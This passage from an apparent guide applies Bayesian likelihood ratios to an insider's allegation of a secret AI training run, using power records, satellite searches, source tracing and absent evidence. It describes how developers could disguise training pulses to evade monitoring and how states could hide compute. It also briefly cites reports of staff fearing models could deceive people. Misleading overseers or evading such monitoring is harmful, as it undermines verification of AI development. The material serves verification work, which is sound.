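If the answer is 50 percent instead of 10, the pulse contributes a ratio of 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The combined ratio then falls from 72 to 14.4, and the probability falls from 96 to 83 percent. If the signals are so closely linked that the weaker adds nothing to the stronger, only the ratio of 9 counts, and the probability is 75 percent.

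The starting probability matters as well:

| Starting probability | Case A, independent | Case A, partly dependent | Case A, fully dependent | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 43% | 32% | 6% |
| 25% | 96% | 83% | 75% | 30% |
| 50% | 99% | 94% | 90% | 56% |

If the evidence is strong and independent, people who start with different opinions of the insider will end up with fairly similar views of the allegation. In case B, they will disagree almost as much as before.

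Case A also assumes that the company's statement about the site was still true in March. Zlotnick warns that such statements lose value with time. In the summer of 1962, Soviet leaders publicly assured others that their military aid to Cuba was purely defensive, but analysts should not have treated this as a permanent commitment, because governments change their minds. A company might say in October that a site only serves customers, then openly start training there in February.

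A small doubt about this greatly changes the result. Suppose the investigator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the site had become an ordinary training site by March, whether or not the insider is right. The evidence is so common at ordinary training sites that this possibility accounts for most of the chance of seeing it without a secret run. The combined ratio drops from 72 to about 4.3, and the probability that the insider is right drops from 96 to 59 percent. The investigator could therefore learn more from finding out exactly what the company said about the site, and when, than from using a better meter.

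### Where the run is supposed to have happened

For an undeclared site, the most informative evidence is usually a large AI data center at the place the insider named, where the company has said it has none. Satellite or thermal images may be enough to find it. Suppose a search would find such a building 70 percent of the time if the allegation is true and 10 percent of the time if it is false, since an insider who was wrong about the training might still know of a real site that the company was keeping quiet for commercial reasons. Finding the building then has a likelihood ratio of 7, which raises the probability of the secret run from 25 to 70 percent.

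For undeclared use of a known site, the best physical evidence is a training pulse that contradicts a specific statement by the company, as in case A. If the company has made no such statement, the best evidence outsiders can usually hope for is a change in power use on dates the insider gave in advance, at a site where such changes are rare. At a busy training campus, even a change on those dates is nearly worthless as evidence, and an independent account from a second employee would probably be stronger evidence than any outside measurement.

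If the company rented capacity through another company, the most informative signal is the provider's network traffic records together with the customer's name. The public substitute is a contract or filing that names the tenant, which would be strong evidence if the company had denied using the site.

### Details that make an allegation checkable

"They trained something enormous this spring" is an allegation that almost no evidence could contradict. Details make it possible for the insider to be wrong, which is why they are useful:

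| Detail | What the investigator can predict | What would count against the allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The building had room and power for the chips by March | An image from April showing an unfinished building |
| Dates | Power use changed when the run started and stopped, if the chips had been idle | A flat record, if the chips were known to be idle beforehand |
| Chip count | The job drew a certain number of megawatts | A grid connection too small for the job |
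| Supplier | A particular cloud company had a cluster of that size | Records showing that it had none |

An insider's chip count is most useful when the insider also knows the type of chip. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, while Epoch AI's figures give 145. The same computing capacity in GB200s would need only about 83 megawatts. If the insider doesn't know the type, the investigator has to accept anything from 83 to 145 megawatts as a match, which makes a match weaker evidence.

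If an insider gives several details, they can also be checked against each other without outside records. For example, 100,000 H100-equivalents running for three weeks would perform about 1.4 × 10^26 eight-bit operations at 40 percent utilization, and less than 4 × 10^26 even at full theoretical speed. If the insider gave that hardware and duration but also said the run took 10^27 operations, at least one of the figures would have to be wrong.

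An honest insider can misremember a date or repeat a colleague's rounded number. Before looking at the records, investigators should decide how large an error they will accept, such as three days either side of the alleged start. If they decide afterward, they will be tempted to widen the limit until the records fit.

Confirming a detail supports the allegation most when an outsider couldn't have known it. A hoaxer could easily read that a company has a large campus in Indiana, but the exact hour at which 100,000 chips changed jobs is much harder to guess. However, if the insider knew of a sudden change in the power records and built a theory around it, finding that change adds nothing, because the evidence that prompted the allegation can't also test it independently. The investigator should therefore ask how the insider knows each detail.

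The most useful details may also be the most dangerous to the source. If only six people knew the start date, publishing it could help the company identify the source. Journalists can check a date against the records without printing it.

### Several reports from one source

A story can seem better supported as more outlets repeat it, even if they add no new evidence. In November 2026, Axios published Mills's *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), which reported the concerns of more than two dozen sources. Two days later, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to 'Trick Us'* (2026) repeated these concerns and linked to the Axios story, so both articles rely on the same investigation.

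The two dozen employees Mills cites are better evidence than one would be, although colleagues who attend the same meetings may share the same mistake. But their fears are about unreleased models in general, which both companies openly say they have, so the story provides hardly any support for an allegation about a particular secret run.

*Phantom Evidence* (2026), a paper on how generative AI can produce false positives in science, explains mathematically why repetition doesn't help. Likelihood ratios multiply only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both assuming the claim is true and assuming it is false. A summary produced entirely from an earlier document can't contain more evidence about the original question than that document did. A news story with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the investigator's 25 percent to 50 percent. If four other outlets copied the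 story and the investigator counted all five separately, the result would be an unjustified 99 percent.

Copying can also introduce errors. TechSpot reported that obscure data centers missing from Epoch AI's survey held roughly 15 percent of the world's AI computing in November 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, 15 percent was the share in the data centers that Epoch AI had found. TechSpot seems to have reversed the figure. Anyone who relied on its version would have thought the survey nearly complete and given far too much weight to an alleged site's absence from it.

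Analysts can avoid double counting by tracing each report to the person, document or measurement it came from and counting that origin once. Two employees who separately watched the run count as two sources, but an employee and a friend who heard about it from that employee count as one.

### Searching until something fits

An investigator who has no site or date to check can search for a suspicious-looking step, but is almost certain to find one whether or not the allegation is true. Epoch AI's database contained 96 sites in late 2026, and a year has about 17 three-week periods, which gives 1,632 combinations of site and period. If each has a 5 percent chance of containing such a step by coincidence, about 82 will. Finding one therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The same step would have a ratio of 8 if the insider had named that site and those weeks beforehand.

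Checking many kinds of evidence has a similar effect. If an investigator checks 20 unrelated records, each with a 5 percent chance of a misleading match, the chance of at least one misleading match is 64 percent. It is fine to check all 20, but the investigator has to count the records that didn't match too. A newspaper article that mentions only the one match would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

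A suspicious step found by searching can still be a useful lead. The investigator can use it to predict something new, for example that the provider's traffic records will show 100,000 chips exchanging data during those weeks, and then test that prediction against records that weren't part of the search.

### The risk of a false accusation

If investigators publish an accusation once they judge it 96 percent likely to be true, and their probabilities are accurate, about one accusation in 25 will be false. If they publish at 75 percent, about one in four will be false. After a false accusation, the company may lose customers, employees who had nothing to do with the alleged project may come under suspicion, and people may be slower to believe the next insider.

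Experienced analysts with far more access than a journalist have made serious mistakes of this kind. Dhami and colleagues (2019), in *Applied Cognitive Psychology*, mention the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as one of the failures that led intelligence agencies to use structured methods. In one such method, Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list every reasonable explanation, compare each piece of evidence with all of them, and try to disprove explanations instead of collecting support for one.

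For the invented allegation, the list might include an announced training run, a batch of evaluations, newly installed chips, customers moved from another site and an honest mistake by the insider. The investigator would then look for evidence that could distinguish a secret run from each of these. For example, a record showing that chips were installed in early March could account for the step up but not the step down three weeks later.

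Rejecting an allegation too quickly is also a mistake. Zlotnick describes how analysts might have dismissed Cuban refugees who said they had seen missiles near Havana. An analyst who thought the Soviet Union would never do anything so foolish would also think the witnesses unreliable, so their reports would be unlikely to change the analyst's mind. Someone who is sure that a respected AI company wouldn't lie could make the same error. The best protection is to judge the insider's access and record before judging the plausibility of the story.

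*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* recommends that a report state the starting assumptions, the evidence used, the evidence missing and the resulting probability. It also recommends accepting "insufficient evidence" as a finding, which would be the right one in case B.

### When nothing turns up

Heuer advises analysts to ask what they should expect to see if a hypothesis were true, and to notice when it is absent. It may be absent because the event didn't happen, because such an event isn't normally visible, because someone concealed it, or because nobody looked. Only the first reason counts against the allegation, so the strength of an absence as evidence depends on how well analysts can rule out the others.

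For a missing signal, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − probability of the signal if the allegation is true) / (1 − probability of the signal if it is false).

In case A, finding no step in the power records would have a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.95, or 0.63, and would reduce the probability from 25 to 17 percent. Finding no training pulse would have a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, and would reduce it from 25 to 4 percent. The missing pulse is much stronger evidence against a run because a real run would produce one 90 percent of the time.

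This assumes that nothing has removed the pulse. If there is an even chance that equipment or software at the site completely smooths its power use, the lack of a pulse reduces the probability only to about 16 percent. The investigator should find out whether the site smooths its power use before drawing any conclusion from a flat record.

A company could also disguise the pulse by changing how it trains. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight such disguises in simulation. The most successful varied the amount of work in each training cycle, and 13 percent of the runs that used it escaped detection over a full day. Nearly all of these would have escaped however long the recording lasted. But in a small experiment, this method needed 93 percent more computation to train an equally good model. Even if the company were certain to disguise any secret run this way, finding no pulse would still lower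 the investigator's belief in the allegation from 25 percent to about 4 percent.

The size of the run matters most when the investigator has no fast meter and must rely on signs such as slower service, delayed research or urgent purchases of extra capacity. Suppose such signs have a 20 percent chance of appearing in any quarter without a secret run. A run using a sixth of the company's chips for three months might raise that chance to 80 percent. If nobody saw any signs, the ratio would be 0.25, and the probability would fall from 25 to 8 percent. A run using 3 percent of the chips for two weeks might raise the chance of signs only to 22 percent. Seeing no signs would then lower the probability only from 25 to about 24.5 percent.

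Failing to find an undeclared site is informative only if the search would probably have found it. If a thorough satellite search of the right area has an 80 percent chance of finding a site with 100,000 chips, finding nothing reduces the probability that the allegation is true from 25 to about 6 percent. A site with 1,000 chips looks much like an ordinary commercial building, so the chance of finding it might be 5 percent, and finding nothing would barely change the probability. Koopmanschap and Barten note that combining independent methods improves the chance of detection, so a search that also covered permits and power connections would be more informative.

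Governments may be able to hide more than companies can. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a post about a proposed international agreement on AI, quotes an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much computing China could secretly divert if it made a competent effort starting a year before the agreement. The group's 80 percent interval is 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. If the world has about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, that is 50,000 to 700,000 of them. The estimate is for a future agreement, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a lack of clear evidence wouldn't rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, even if an intelligence agency were searching for it.

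A company needs far fewer chips than that for some important work. DeepSeek reported that it used 512 chips to turn V3 into its reasoning model R1. If an insider alleged a secret post-training run of that size at a large American developer, outsiders would expect to find no physical trace. Finding none would therefore not change the probability that the allegation is true, which would still depend on the insider's credibility.
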